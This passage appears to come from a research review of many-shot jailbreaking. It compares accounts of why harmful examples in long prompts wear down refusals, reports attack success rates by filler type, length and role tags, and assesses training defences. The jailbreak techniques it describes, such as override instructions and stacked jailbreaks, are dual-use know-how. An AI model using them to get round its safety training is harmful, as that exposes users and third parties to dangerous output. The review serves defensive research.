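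Millière suggested in 2023 that harmful examples act like a short burst of training, but he argued only by analogy. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence in the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They first ran harmful and harmless requests without examples and found the directions in which the activations varied most. These directions largely separated the two kinds of request. They then placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful dialogues before the same harmful request and measured where its activations fell along these directions.

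With one example dialogue, the request's activations were among those of other harmful requests, and the models refused it. The activations moved closer to those of harmless requests with 2, 4 and 8 dialogues, and were among them with 16. The examples therefore seem to make the model represent the request as harmless.

Similar gradual movement also occurs without fine-tuning or harmful content. Anil and colleagues replaced the role tags in a conversation with the words "banana" and "orange" and tracked the model's internal representations of these words. At first the model had the roles reversed, but over the conversation the representations came to resemble those of the correct tags. An ideal Bayesian learner might produce similar drift as its belief grew. Chen and colleagues don't report a control in which harmless dialogues precede the harmful request, so it is unclear how much of the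 movement comes from the harmful content and how much from any long run of dialogue in the prompt.

Their mathematical argument for the fine-tuning account has two steps. One comes from *Learning without training* (2025), a study of how a prompt can act like a change of weights. Part of a transformer layer multiplies the output of its attention heads by a matrix of weights $W$. Call that output $a(x)$ for a request on its own and $a(c,x)$ when some context $c$ comes before it. Then

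$$W a(c,x) = (W + \Delta W)\,a(x), \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W\,[a(c,x) - a(x)]\,a(x)^{T}}{\lVert a(x)\rVert^{2}}$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms that this is exactly true. Adding the context has the same effect on this step as changing the weights by $\Delta W$ and leaving the context out.

However, the identity holds for any context, including a cake recipe, so it can't show that harmful examples in particular amount to harmful training. $\Delta W$ also depends on the request $x$, whereas fine-tuning makes one change to the weights that applies to every request.

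The other step connects the context to training on harmful answers. Chen and colleagues write the shift in the request's activations $Z$ as

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta L_i$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the model's weights, $L_i$ is the NLL of the $i$-th harmful answer, and $\eta$ is the size of the training step. This is how the activations would move if someone trained the model slightly on the $N$ examples. But the derivation defines the activations with context as the result of such a training step, so it assumes the equivalence that it is supposed to prove.

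The formula doesn't explain why longer prompts work better either. It divides by $N$, the number of examples, so if every example pushes the activations in the same direction by the same amount, 16 examples move them no further than one. Chen and colleagues' formula for real fine-tuning adds up the examples without dividing, so the shift would grow with $N$. To get the same growth from a prompt, $\eta$ would have to increase in proportion to $N$, and they don't explain why it should. They also use the word "proves" in the main argument but call the derivation an approximation when they discuss its limits.

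### Tests that could separate the accounts

The Bayesian and fine-tuning accounts may partly describe the same process. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reviews research showing that gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train neural networks, can approximate ideal Bayesian prediction. It also cites a hypothesis that small transformers approximate Bayesian inference by taking a few such steps and that larger ones come closer by taking more. If so, a model could do something like fine-tuning internally and behave roughly like a Bayesian learner. The additive effect of steering doesn't distinguish the accounts either, because all three can describe the influence of examples as a vector added to the model's activations, and steering adds another vector.

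A longer curve could rule out some of the proposed formulas. On yes-or-no questions, the averaging model predicts that the distance between NLL and its floor will halve each time the number of examples doubles. The Bayesian formulas, with or without discounting, predict that each doubling will shrink the distance by a larger factor than the last. Bigelow and colleagues stopped at 128 examples, but a million-token window has room for thousands of short questions. Researchers would have to measure NLL, because success rates would be too close to 100% to show a difference.

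Prompts that mix compliant and refusing dialogues would test whether the effects of examples average or accumulate. Suppose an attacker lengthens a prompt while keeping three-quarters of its dialogues compliant and the rest refusals. If the effects average, the success rate should level off at a value that depends only on the mixture. If the model acts as a Bayesian learner choosing between a speaker who nearly always complies and one who nearly always refuses, it should become more certain of the compliant speaker as the surplus of compliant dialogues grows. But a Bayesian learner that also considers a speaker who refuses a quarter of the time would settle on that speaker, so a success rate that levels off at about 75% could fit either explanation.

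There is some evidence that the order of the examples matters, although the averaging model, the simple Bayesian formulas, and Chen and colleagues' formula for the shift in activations all ignore it. While developing a defence that adds one example of a refusal to the prompt, Chen and colleagues found that its effect depended heavily on its position. Llama 3.1 8B answered 63.5% of *HarmBench* requests after 32 harmful dialogues. Placing the refusal at the start of the prompt reduced this to 58.0%, placing it in the middle to 42.5%, and placing it after the final request to 4.2%. The last figure is hard to compare with the others because the refusal then comes between the request and the model's reply. The difference between the start and the middle is a fairer comparison, and it suggests that later examples have more influence.

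To test the fine-tuning account, researchers would need to fine-tune a model slightly on the same harmful dialogues that they put in a prompt, then check whether fine-tuning and prompting shift the activations in the same direction. They would also need to repeat the test with harmless dialogues of the same length. If harmless dialogues shifted the activations for a harmful request almost as far, the drift would have little to do with learning harmful behaviour.

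The Bayesian account, too, has trouble explaining why harmless filler has jailbroken some models. If the compliant and the refusing speaker are equally likely to produce a dialogue, its likelihood ratio is 1, so adding thousands of such dialogues should leave the odds unchanged. The start-token version of the averaging model at least allows for this effect, because any added text can draw attention away from the beginning of the prompt.

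## Whether the examples or the length does the damage

If harmless text can jailbreak a model as well as harmful examples can, learning a bad pattern can't be the whole explanation for many-shot jailbreaking. In May 2025, Kim and colleagues reported this result for several models and concluded that a prompt's length matters more than its contents. Their detailed figures support a narrower claim, because harmless filler weakened refusals only in some models, and only in tests where the prompt also told the model to ignore its safety rules. In the longest prompts, the type of filler still made a large difference.

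### Filling the same space with different text

Kim and colleagues mainly tested six open models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 72 billion. They chose 50 clearly harmful requests that models refused when asked directly, and put one at the end of each prompt. They ran each test five times with the examples in different random orders. GPT-4o judged the answers and was right about 96% of the time when checked against labelled samples.

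Up to 128,000 tokens of text came before the request in each prompt. Some prompts contained harmful questions and answers from public datasets, and others contained harmless ones or an equal mixture of the two. Some repeated a single example hundreds of times. The rest used essays or lorem ipsum, a mock-Latin placeholder text, either as continuous prose or arranged as questions and answers.

An instruction came before the filler. In most tests it was an override instruction, which told the model that its safety rules no longer applied. With that instruction, Llama 3.1 70B complied with these percentages of requests:

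| Filler | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | 4 | 2 | 4 | 85 |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 29 | 2 | 2 | 68 |
| Harmless questions and answers | 90 | 45 | 1 | 33 |
| Mock-Latin questions and answers | 61 | 47 | 0 | 76 |
| Essays | 21 | 91 | 47 | 15 |
| Mock-Latin prose | 47 | 56 | 28 | 95 |

Prompts of the same length had very different effects. At 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, harmless and meaningless filler worked far better than harmful examples. At 128,000 tokens, harmful examples worked more than twice as often as harmless ones, and the essays had lost most of their effect. With 50 requests, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points, but the range from 15% to 95% is much too wide to be due to chance.

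Llama 3.1 8B also complied less often after harmful examples than after other text. It complied with at most 10% of requests after harmful examples of about 250 tokens each, and with up to 44% after essays. At 128,000 tokens, however, it complied with about 5% or fewer, regardless of the type of filler.

Results for Qwen2.5 7B show most clearly that the content of a long prompt affects whether the attack works. At full length, the model complied with 87% of requests after varied harmful examples, 71% after harmless ones and 10% after mock-Latin questions and answers. It complied with 4% after one harmful example repeated 512 times. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Kim and colleagues tested with its filter switched off, complied with 31% after 512 varied harmful examples and 3% after 512 copies of a harmless one.

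### A curve that rises, falls and rises again

In many of the tests by Kim and colleagues, the success rate rose with the first few examples, fell to almost nothing, and in some models jumped near the end of the context window, whereas on Claude 2.0 it had climbed steadily. In the test with harmful examples and the override instruction, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 3% of requests when given no examples, 49% after two, none after 16 and 85% after 512.

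Long context can't explain the early rise, because a single harmless example of about 250 tokens raised the same model's rate from 3% to 83%. More likely, the example made the override instruction more effective by showing an assistant that answers questions.

The fall may have a similar cause. The override instruction is at the start of the prompt, so each added example moves it further from the request and adds text that could weaken its effect. Harmful examples also weakened a more aggressive override instruction. With that instruction, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 87% of requests when the prompt contained no examples, but only 2% when it contained 32 harmful ones.

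When the researchers replaced the override with an ordinary instruction to be helpful, the early rise disappeared. None of the six models complied with more than 10% of requests after 256 harmful examples. After 512, Qwen2.5 7B complied with 92%, Llama 3.1 70B with 78% and Qwen2.5 14B with 22%, while the other three stayed below 5%.

That late jump came at 128,000 tokens, the most that the Llama models can accept. Kim and colleagues doubled the prompt length at each step, so they had no measurements between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens to show whether refusals weakened gradually or failed suddenly near the limit. Arora and colleagues had already found that many models perform worse near the end of their context windows. A malfunctioning model could lose its ability to refuse along with other abilities. The judge could also count such a failure as a successful attack, because its instructions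 focused on whether the model accepted the request, not on whether the answer was useful.

All the tests of harmless filler used the override instruction, so they show that harmless text can help a jailbreak succeed, but not that it can jailbreak a model on its own.

### Length and the number of examples

To separate the effect of context length from that of the number of examples, Kim and colleagues made three sets of harmful examples, with average lengths of about 1,000, 250 and 60 tokens per example. These are the percentages for Llama 3.1 70B, again with the override instruction.

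| Prompt length | Examples of 1,000 tokens | Examples of 250 tokens | Examples of 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 61 | 34 | 73 |
| 8,000 tokens | 6 | 2 | 68 |
| 32,000 tokens | 2 | 4 | 23 |
| 128,000 tokens | 88 | 85 | 80 |

The bottom row is the best evidence that length matters. Those prompts contained 128, 512 and 2,048 examples, yet the attack succeeded at nearly the same rate in each. The number of examples alone was a poor predictor of success. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded 68% of the time in a prompt of 8,000 tokens, 4% in one of 32,000 and 88% in one of 128,000.

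But length was an equally poor predictor at 8,000 tokens, where the success rate ranged from 2% to 68%. Kim and colleagues explain that the number of examples in a given length affects only the point at which the success rate begins to fall. That is a fair description of the table, but it means that predicting the success of a medium-length prompt requires knowing both its length and its number of examples.

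On Llama 3.1 70B, 256 harmful examples took up 64,000 tokens and succeeded 4% of the time. A prompt with 256 harmful and 256 harmless examples was twice as long and succeeded 68% of the time. At that length, the rate was 85% when all the examples were harmful and 33% when none were. Both length and harmful content therefore seem to have mattered, with the extra length having the larger effect. On Qwen2.5 7B, however, the mixture succeeded 50% of the time, less often than either all-harmful or all-harmless examples.

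### Why the results differ from the 2024 study

The override instruction explains only part of the disagreement. With an ordinary instruction and 256 harmful examples, no model that Kim and colleagues tested complied with more than a tenth of requests, whereas Claude 2.0 had complied with more than a third in every category after 205 examples.

The findings conflict less than they appear to. On Llama 3.1 8B, Kim and colleagues found that NLL fell steadily while the attack success rate stayed close to zero, so a model can keep refusing even when NLL falls as it did in the 2024 study.

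The models also differed in training, as Meta had trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks. Kim and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter model with its base version. The base version was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones, while the finished model was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Safety training may have taught the finished model to recognise a run of harmful dialogues as a warning sign. If so, the advantage of harmless filler on Llama models is due more to Meta's training than to a general effect of long prompts.

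Yet Chen and colleagues usually jailbroke the same finished model with 32 harmful dialogues, while Kim and colleagues never succeeded with that many. The format of the dialogues might explain the difference. Kim and colleagues labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", apparently in plain text instead of with the model's own role tags. In Ackerman and Panickssery's earlier tests, harmful questions and answers with made-up tags almost never jailbroke this model. The requests, examples and judges also differed, so the format is only one possible reason.

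The two studies also differ on whether varying the topics of the examples strengthens the attack. It did on Claude 2.0 in the 2024 study, but Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage over examples on one topic. They suggest that the source of the examples might matter, because they used public datasets, whereas the 2024 researchers had a model write new ones. Public examples would be weaker if the attack depends on harmful material that the target hasn't seen before.

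The topic of the examples still made some difference in the longest prompts. Llama 3.1 70B complied with every request after examples about crime, but with only 43% after examples about discrimination. Discrimination was also the least effective topic on Qwen2.5 14B. These results are consistent with the failure of discriminatory examples on Claude 2.0. That failure is also evidence that length alone was not enough to jailbreak Claude 2.0.

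Zhang and colleagues found that content had stronger effects in short prompts for image-reading models. They kept the number of examples at eight and varied what the examples contained. The success rate of text attacks on GPT-5.4 rose from 26% when the harmful examples covered one category to 42% when they covered eight. In a separate test, it fell from 36% when all eight examples were harmful to 12% when only two were, close to the 11% with no examples. These prompts were too short to reveal any weakening from length. The harmless examples may also have included refusals, which would encourage the model to refuse in a way that ordinary harmless questions and answers would not.

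### Refusals in long documents

Tests with ordinary documents can show whether refusals weaken even without invented dialogues in the prompt. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,543 cases, each pairing a web document or several related ones with an instruction likely to produce an unsafe answer. The documents averaged about 5,400 words. All 16 models tested gave safe answers less often with the document than with the instruction alone. GPT-4o's safety rate fell from 74% to 40%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 74% to 13%.

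The scoring exaggerates the drop. Lu and colleagues placed the instruction before the document in one run and after it in another, and counted a case as safe only if both answers were safe. The test without a document required only one safe answer. If the results were independent, a model that answers safely 90% of the time would pass both runs only 81% of the time. The scoring could therefore explain most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's fall from 90% to 78%, but not most of Llama 3.1 8B's fall to 13%, because the same calculation predicts about 55%.

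Lu and colleagues also varied the document's content while keeping its length the same. The four models they tested were least safe with relevant documents, and about equally safe with unrelated documents as with random words. As relevant documents got longer, the Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words, then changed little as the text grew. Length seems to have mattered for Llama, while the GPT models lost most of their safety from any closely relevant material in the prompt.

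More recent models usually still refuse an explicit request inside a long text. As a control condition in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) placed 100 harmful requests word for word in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. Across 15 models, the average share of safe responses fell from 100% without added context to 95% at the longest length. Gemini 3 Flash was the exception, falling to 55%. These figures may overstate how reliably some models refuse, because a model that overlooks the request also gives a safe response. Even so, any general weakening was small in most of these models at 64,000 tokens, half the length at which Kim and colleagues saw the late jump.

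Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* that longer contexts can make jailbreaks more successful even without harmful examples.

### Refusals in long agent sessions

Software agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as search engines, build up long contexts in normal use. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave four models harmful tasks with simulated tools and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random tokens as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length tested. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate started at about 80% and fell as the padding grew, to about 10% according to the paper's abstract but by half according to its main text.

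Grok 4 Fast refused less often at 200,000 tokens, but it did not do more successful harm, because its score on harmless tasks had fallen to zero and it was failing at almost everything. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, and its score on harmless tasks halved. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of its additional refusals. A refusal rate can therefore rise or fall because a model can no longer handle its context.

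Refusals can also weaken in much shorter sessions. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, gave 11 models harmful requests about images, with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in and reading text. The rate of failing to refuse was higher with tools for every model, by 5.7 percentage points on average. For Claude Opus 4.7, it rose from 20.8% to 25.5%.

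Among requests that a model refused without tools, failures to refuse became more common as it made more tool calls. That could partly reflect selection, since a model that has decided to refuse has little reason to keep calling tools. A more informative experiment used a fake zoom tool that returned the original image unchanged. Models failed to refuse about as often with the fake tool as with a working one (34.2% and 34.0%). Repeating the user's request just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average. Takehi and colleagues suggest that the model overlooks the request's harmful purpose when tool results pile up after it.

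This explanation doesn't transfer easily to many-shot jailbreaking, where the harmful request comes last in the prompt. If harmless filler weakens refusals there, it must do so some other way, such as through the loss of attention that the averaging model allows for.

### How to separate the two effects

The evidence leaves room for two effects. One is that the model learns a harmful pattern from the examples, and the other is that refusals weaken in long contexts whatever they contain. A simple way to write this is

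$$\log \text{odds of compliance} = b + g(n) + h(L)$$

where $n$ is the number of harmful dialogues, $L$ is the prompt's total length and $b$ is the model's starting tendency to comply. If only pattern learning matters, $h$ is flat, and adding harmless text won't help the attacker. If only general weakening matters, $g$ is flat, and replacing harmless dialogues with harmful ones of the same length makes no difference. The two could also interact, for instance if examples have more influence once the prompt is long.

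To measure both, researchers would have to vary $n$ and $L$ independently. They could put 0, 16, 64 or 256 harmful dialogues into prompts of 64,000, 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, and fill the remaining space with harmless dialogues or essays. Using a model with a million-token window would keep every prompt well below its limit. The prompts should use the model's real role tags and an ordinary instruction, so that no second jailbreak affects the result. Varying the distance between the harmful dialogues and the request would show whether their position matters.

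Studies of other abilities have used similar controls. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) padded a prompt containing a good worked example, either by repeating that example or by adding unrelated ones, and found that length alone reduced accuracy. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared normal agent sessions with compressed and padded ones. Success declined with the number of steps, and shortening the context made the decline steeper. Neither study measured refusals, and their results differ, so length may not affect every task in the same way.

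The test would also need harmless questions at every length, to distinguish a loss of refusals from a general breakdown. Another check would be to use examples of a different bad behaviour, such as 256 dialogues in which the assistant is rude. If these make the model ruder but no more willing to give dangerous instructions, it has learned a specific pattern. If harmless dialogues of the same length make it both ruder and more willing to give such instructions, its safety training has weakened more generally, and further training against harmful dialogues alone may not fix the problem.

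## Training models to resist the attack

Training can increase the number of harmful examples needed to jailbreak a model, but results differ on whether it can stop further examples from helping the attacker. Anil and colleagues found that training raised the intercept of the power law but left the exponent almost unchanged, even when they trained on the attack itself. In April 2025, Ackerman and Panickssery trained a small Llama model on longer attacks and got a nearly flat curve, meaning that additional examples barely helped the attacker.

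### Ordinary safety training

Anil and colleagues measured the attack at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both of which used ordinary conversations between people and an assistant. As training went on, harmful answers became less likely when the prompt contained a few examples, so the NLL curve moved up, but its slope stayed about the same. They saw this for insults with both methods, and for deceptive requests with reinforcement learning.

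According to the caption to these plots, training lowers the intercept, but according to the main text, it raises it. The main text is right for a curve of NLL, since less likely answers have higher NLL. In both passages, training makes harmful behaviour less likely.

Reinforcement learning can raise NLL without making a model more reluctant. If the model becomes more confident in its preferred wording, the NLL of other wordings rises, whether they are harmful or not. To check for this, the researchers recalculated the NLL of insults after making the model's predictions artificially more or less confident. The best setting reversed only a small part of the increase in the intercept from reinforcement learning, so overconfidence wasn't the main cause.

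### Training on the attack itself

Ordinary conversations contain no many-shot attacks, so Anil and colleagues next added some to the training data. In the supervised version, each training prompt had between 1 and 10 examples. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmful or harmless, but the target answer was always harmless. Training used about 1.07 billion tokens. They then measured NLL with up to 30 examples, three times the longest attack in the training data. Harmful answers started out less likely than before training, but additional examples still made them more likely at about the same rate as before.

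Before this training, harmless examples in the prompt made a harmless answer more likely. After enough training, they made no difference, apparently because the model had already learned what such answers look like. However, the model could still pick up harmful behaviour from its prompt.

For the reinforcement learning version, the researchers took a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. They replaced the prompts that normally teach harmlessness with attacks of up to 10 examples, and the preference model penalised harmful answers. Again the intercept rose and the exponent didn't change. The result was qualitatively the same even when attacks made up as much as half of all training prompts.

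In this version, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmless answers rose too. Anil and colleagues suggest that the model had drifted from the style of the prepared answers. The same drift could explain part of the rise for harmful answers, in which case the model's safety improved less than it appears to in the plots.

A larger gap in these experiments is that the researchers judged the targeted training by NLL and didn't report how often the trained models complied. They also published no fitted exponents or error bars, and the plotted NLLs of harmful answers range only from about 250 to 330, so a moderate fall in the exponent would be hard to see. Because NLL also depends on the wording of the prepared answers, a model could keep refusing while its curve stayed as steep as before.

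Anil and colleagues leave open the possibility that a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning would do better, though they expect this to be hard to achieve without unintended damage.

### When a delay is enough

How much protection a higher intercept gives depends on the size of the context window. For the invented yes-or-no question with $C = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, 256 examples brought NLL down to 0.5. A million-token window holds about 3,700 examples of 270 tokens. For the attacker to need all of them, training would have to raise $C$ to

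$$C = 0.5 \times 3{,}700^{0.5} \approx 30$$

With one example in the prompt, the model would then give the harmful answer about once in ten trillion attempts. That rate is hard to reach through safety training, and longer context windows require an even lower one. Between 4,000 tokens and a million, the number of examples that fit grows about 250-fold, so $C$ has to grow 16-fold to offset the increase. If the exponent is only 0.1, however, $C$ has to grow just 1.7-fold. Delaying the attack could therefore be enough for a model with a fixed context window and a small exponent.

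A second jailbreak in the same prompt could remove much of this protection. If it halved $C$ from 30 to 15, the attacker would need 900 examples instead of about 3,700. Anil and colleagues tried two such combinations. One added a simple jailbreak that pushes the model to begin its reply by agreeing. This increased the success rate for requests about illegal or regulated goods at every prompt length they tested. The other added a string of tokens optimised to defeat safety training. It made harmful answers far more likely in prompts with no examples, but had much less effect in longer prompts.

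### What training changes in the Bayesian account

In the Bayesian account, training that only lowers the prior for harmful behaviour delays the attack. To stop it permanently, training would also have to change how the model behaves once the evidence has accumulated. Arora and colleagues used their formula to look for both changes.

The toy models had learned from five artificial sources, and larger models needed more fine-tuning on a single source before their priors shifted. The fine-tuning used between 1% and 100% as much text as five passes through the original training data. Small amounts strongly changed the prior but left the models able to imitate the other four sources when prompted to. Larger amounts also damaged that ability.

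The effect of model size is easy to exaggerate in such an experiment. When every model made the same number of passes through the original data, the small models hadn't finished learning it, and fine-tuning seemed to erase their knowledge much faster than that of the large models. Arora and colleagues therefore gave all the models the same total computation in their main experiments. This removed most of the difference in how fast the models lost knowledge, but not the difference in how fast the prior shifted.

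They also tried direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse continuations. DPO changed more of the models' knowledge about the unwanted sources than supervised fine-tuning did. It also made the models worse at predicting the preferred source, a known problem with the method.

For a real model, Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's instruction training. On harmful requests, they measured the probability of a short phrase that opens a compliant answer, which avoids most of the problems of summing negative log-likelihood over several paragraphs. The instruction-trained model had a lower prior for answering harmful requests and for the three malign personality traits in the test. In the fitted curves, it still settled on the harmful behaviour after enough examples. They conclude that training reduced the prior without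 making the behaviour harder to learn from a prompt.

Their fitted numbers only partly support that. The efficiency parameter, which sets how much evidence the model takes from each example, more than doubled on harmful requests, from 0.015 to 0.035, but fell by more than half on each of the personality traits. The probability of the compliant phrase fell from 85% to 39% for a model that has fully adopted the harmful behaviour. Taken at face value, the 39% is a ceiling on the attack's success, much like the higher floor for NLL that Anil and colleagues had hoped for.

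Neither number is very reliable by itself. The efficiency and the fitted probabilities together determine how far an example shifts the odds, so a fitting program can raise one and lower the other with little effect on the curve. The formula also fitted harmful requests badly, with an average error of 0.19 for the finished model, compared with 0.015 to 0.024 for the personality traits. The comparison is enough to conclude that the finished model could still be jailbroken, but not that only the prior had changed.

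### Meta's training for Llama 3

Meta had already trained that finished model against many-shot attacks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes supervised fine-tuning on examples in which the assistant answers safely after unsafe demonstrations. According to the report, this neutralised even attacks with 256 demonstrations and had little or no effect on unnecessary refusals.

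The published evidence for this is thin. Meta used private tests and compared its model with unnamed competitors, and it acknowledges that outsiders can't reproduce the numbers. The results cover only the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, and don't show how its failure rate changes as the number of examples grows. The final request in each test was unrelated to the examples. On Claude 2.0, examples from other topics usually made the attack weaker, so Meta's version was probably easier to resist than one with matching examples. Meta had no harmless requests for the many-shot test, so it couldn't check whether the model had started refusing ordinary questions that follow a run of unsafe dialogue.

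Outside tests give mixed results. When Kim and colleagues used an ordinary instruction, their results agreed with Meta's claim at 256 examples, but the 70-billion-parameter model usually complied at 512. In other researchers' tests, the 8-billion-parameter model often complied after a few dozen examples. Meta may have protected its largest model better than its smallest, or the protection may depend on the format of the attack.

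*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also reports a finding about model size that seems to contradict the toy-model result. Models with 8 billion parameters needed a larger share of safety data than those with 70 billion to reach comparable safety, because the larger models were better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. However, Meta was balancing rule-breaking answers against unnecessary refusals, whereas Arora and colleagues were measuring how hard it was to suppress a behaviour that examples could bring back. A large model could quickly learn which requests to refuse and still be slow to lose the underlying behaviour.

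### A nearly flat curve on Llama 3.1 8B

Ackerman and Panickssery gave the finished Llama 3.1 8B more training of the kind Meta describes. They used about 4,000 training examples, some of them many-shot attacks and the rest ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles. Each attack contained 8 to 65 examples of insults or 8 to 49 examples of harmful answers, and ended with the assistant returning to good behaviour. Half of the attacks used the model's real role tags and the rest used made-up ones. They trained the model only on the assistant's final reply in each attack, not on the insults or harmful answers before it.

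They tested the result on new questions from the two training sources and on harmful questions from two other sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of two judges, rated these percentages of answers as inappropriate after 48 examples, or after 28 examples for the third source of harmful questions.

| Test questions | Real tags, before training | Real tags, after | Made-up tags, before training | Made-up tags, after |
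|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, used in training | 44 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful, second source | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, third source | 21 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Insults, used in training | 96 | 0 | 73 | 1 |

The attack almost stopped working, even on questions from sources that the training hadn't covered. With real tags, the trained model's curve no longer fell on three of the four sets. On the second source of harmful questions it clearly rose, so more examples made a harmful answer less likely. Oddly, the curve still fell on the set of harmful questions closest to the training data. On that set with made-up tags, the slope went from −0.022 to −0.013 per doubling of the number of examples, so about 60% of it remained.

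Anil and colleagues had warned that removing this weakness might also reduce a model's ability to learn from examples. Ackerman and Panickssery tested for that with a puzzle in which the model must infer, from examples alone, that it should label each digit in a string of ones and zeros as odd or even. The trained model did as well as the original with up to 64 examples. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one simple task, and the training data had included number puzzles specifically to preserve this ability.

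The trained model refused fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous than the original did. Its score on a standard test of conversation fell from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, a difference well within chance. In long, friendly conversations, the judges preferred the original model's answers by more than two to one. The trained model's answers had become less explanatory, and Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that more varied harmless training data would fix this.

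Two other methods, MTSA and MUSE, train models on unsafe conversations with several turns, but they seem to have been less effective and had worse side effects. Chen and colleagues tested them as comparisons for their own defence. On Llama 3.1 8B, MTSA lowered the many-shot success rate on *HarmBench* from 63.5% to 28.0%, and MUSE to 25.0%. Each reduced accuracy on school maths problems by two or three percentage points, and MUSE also raised the rate of unnecessary refusals on one test from 9% to 28%. The length of these attacks is unclear because Chen and colleagues give the 63.5% figure for 32 examples in one place and for 64 in another.

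Ackerman and Panickssery flattened the curves further by training the model on the fake assistant's harmful answers as well as on the final reply. They hoped this would teach it to distinguish the fake assistant from itself. They found no harm in their tests, but abandoned the method because the model might have been learning to misbehave. They also tried adding vectors to the model's activations to mark which text came from the user. This either had no effect on the attack or disrupted ordinary learning from examples too.

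### How far the result reaches

The tests covered one small model and at most 48 examples. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the training would fail at 32,000 tokens. If the projection is right, an attacker could get past the training with a prompt of that length, because Kim and colleagues gave the same model prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, although Ackerman and Panickssery give its context window as 8,192 tokens.

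The projection depends heavily on the assumed threshold, so running longer attacks on the trained model would be a better guide. Those tests should use the model's real role tags, since plain-text labels might weaken the attack.

Another gap is that training on harmful dialogues may not protect against attacks that use harmless filler, as Kim and colleagues warn. Ackerman and Panickssery included harmless conversations in their tests, but only to check that the model still behaved normally in them. They didn't follow those conversations with a harmful request.

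### Stripping out the role tags

A company that hosts a model can delete any role tags from a user's message before the model reads it. The attacker then has to mark the speakers in the fake dialogue some other way, which these tests simulate with made-up tags. On the untrained Llama model, stripping the tags alone stopped nearly all the harmful answers, but not the insults. Combining tag stripping with training gave the highest NLLs overall. Stripping can't protect a model that people download and run themselves, because they control the input.

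Anil and colleagues had found almost the opposite on Claude 2.0. They swapped the user's and assistant's tags, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". In their test with insults, these changes moved the intercept but not the slope, and if anything made the attack stronger. They suggest this happened because the new formats were unlike anything in the model's safety training.

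Ackerman and Panickssery think the difference may come partly from their model's weakness. A small model may not treat randomly chosen symbols as speaker labels, and so may not follow the pattern. The labels in the Claude tests were also easier to interpret. On a more capable model, stripping the tags might therefore do little, or even help the attacker, unless the developer also trains the model on attacks with unfamiliar labels.

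### Why the studies disagree

The amount of training can't explain why only one study flattened the curve. The supervised experiment on Claude used over a billion tokens, while the 4,000 Llama examples would have totaled only about 33 million even if each had filled an 8,192-token window.

The length of the attacks used in training is a more likely explanation. The Claude models were trained on attacks of up to 10 examples and tested on attacks of up to 30, while the Llama model was never tested on attacks longer than those in its training. The Llama model's flat curve may show only that training works at the lengths it covers. But length can't be the full explanation either. If it were, the Claude curve should have flattened up to 10 examples and steepened after that, and Anil and colleagues report no such change.

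Ackerman and Panickssery write that without made-up tags in the training data, the trained model didn't generalise beyond its training set. This is plausible, because varied tags would stop the model from simply learning to refuse after one familiar format. Published results for a model trained without the made-up tags would make the claim more convincing.

The models also differ in their earlier training. Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 8B against many-shot attacks, so the 4,000 examples may have strengthened a partial defence. The Claude models had no such earlier training, as far as the published description shows. Nobody has reported using the 4,000-example training on a large model, or on one not already trained against the attack.

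Only the Llama study also checked the models' own answers. This probably matters more than whether NLL is averaged or summed over an answer's tokens, because dividing by an answer's length shifts its curve on a log-log plot without changing the slope. On the harmful questions closest to its training data, the trained Llama model's curve was still falling after 48 examples, yet 98% of its answers were appropriate. The trained Claude models might have refused just as reliably at 30 examples, even though their curves were still falling.

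## Whether more reasoning weakens the attack

A developer can also scale up a language model without adding parameters, by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, use this inference-time compute to write out a chain of reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they reply. Larger models aren't reliably harder to jailbreak, but extra reasoning could help a model recognize the pattern in its prompt and refuse to follow it.

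### Arithmetic with wrong answers in the examples

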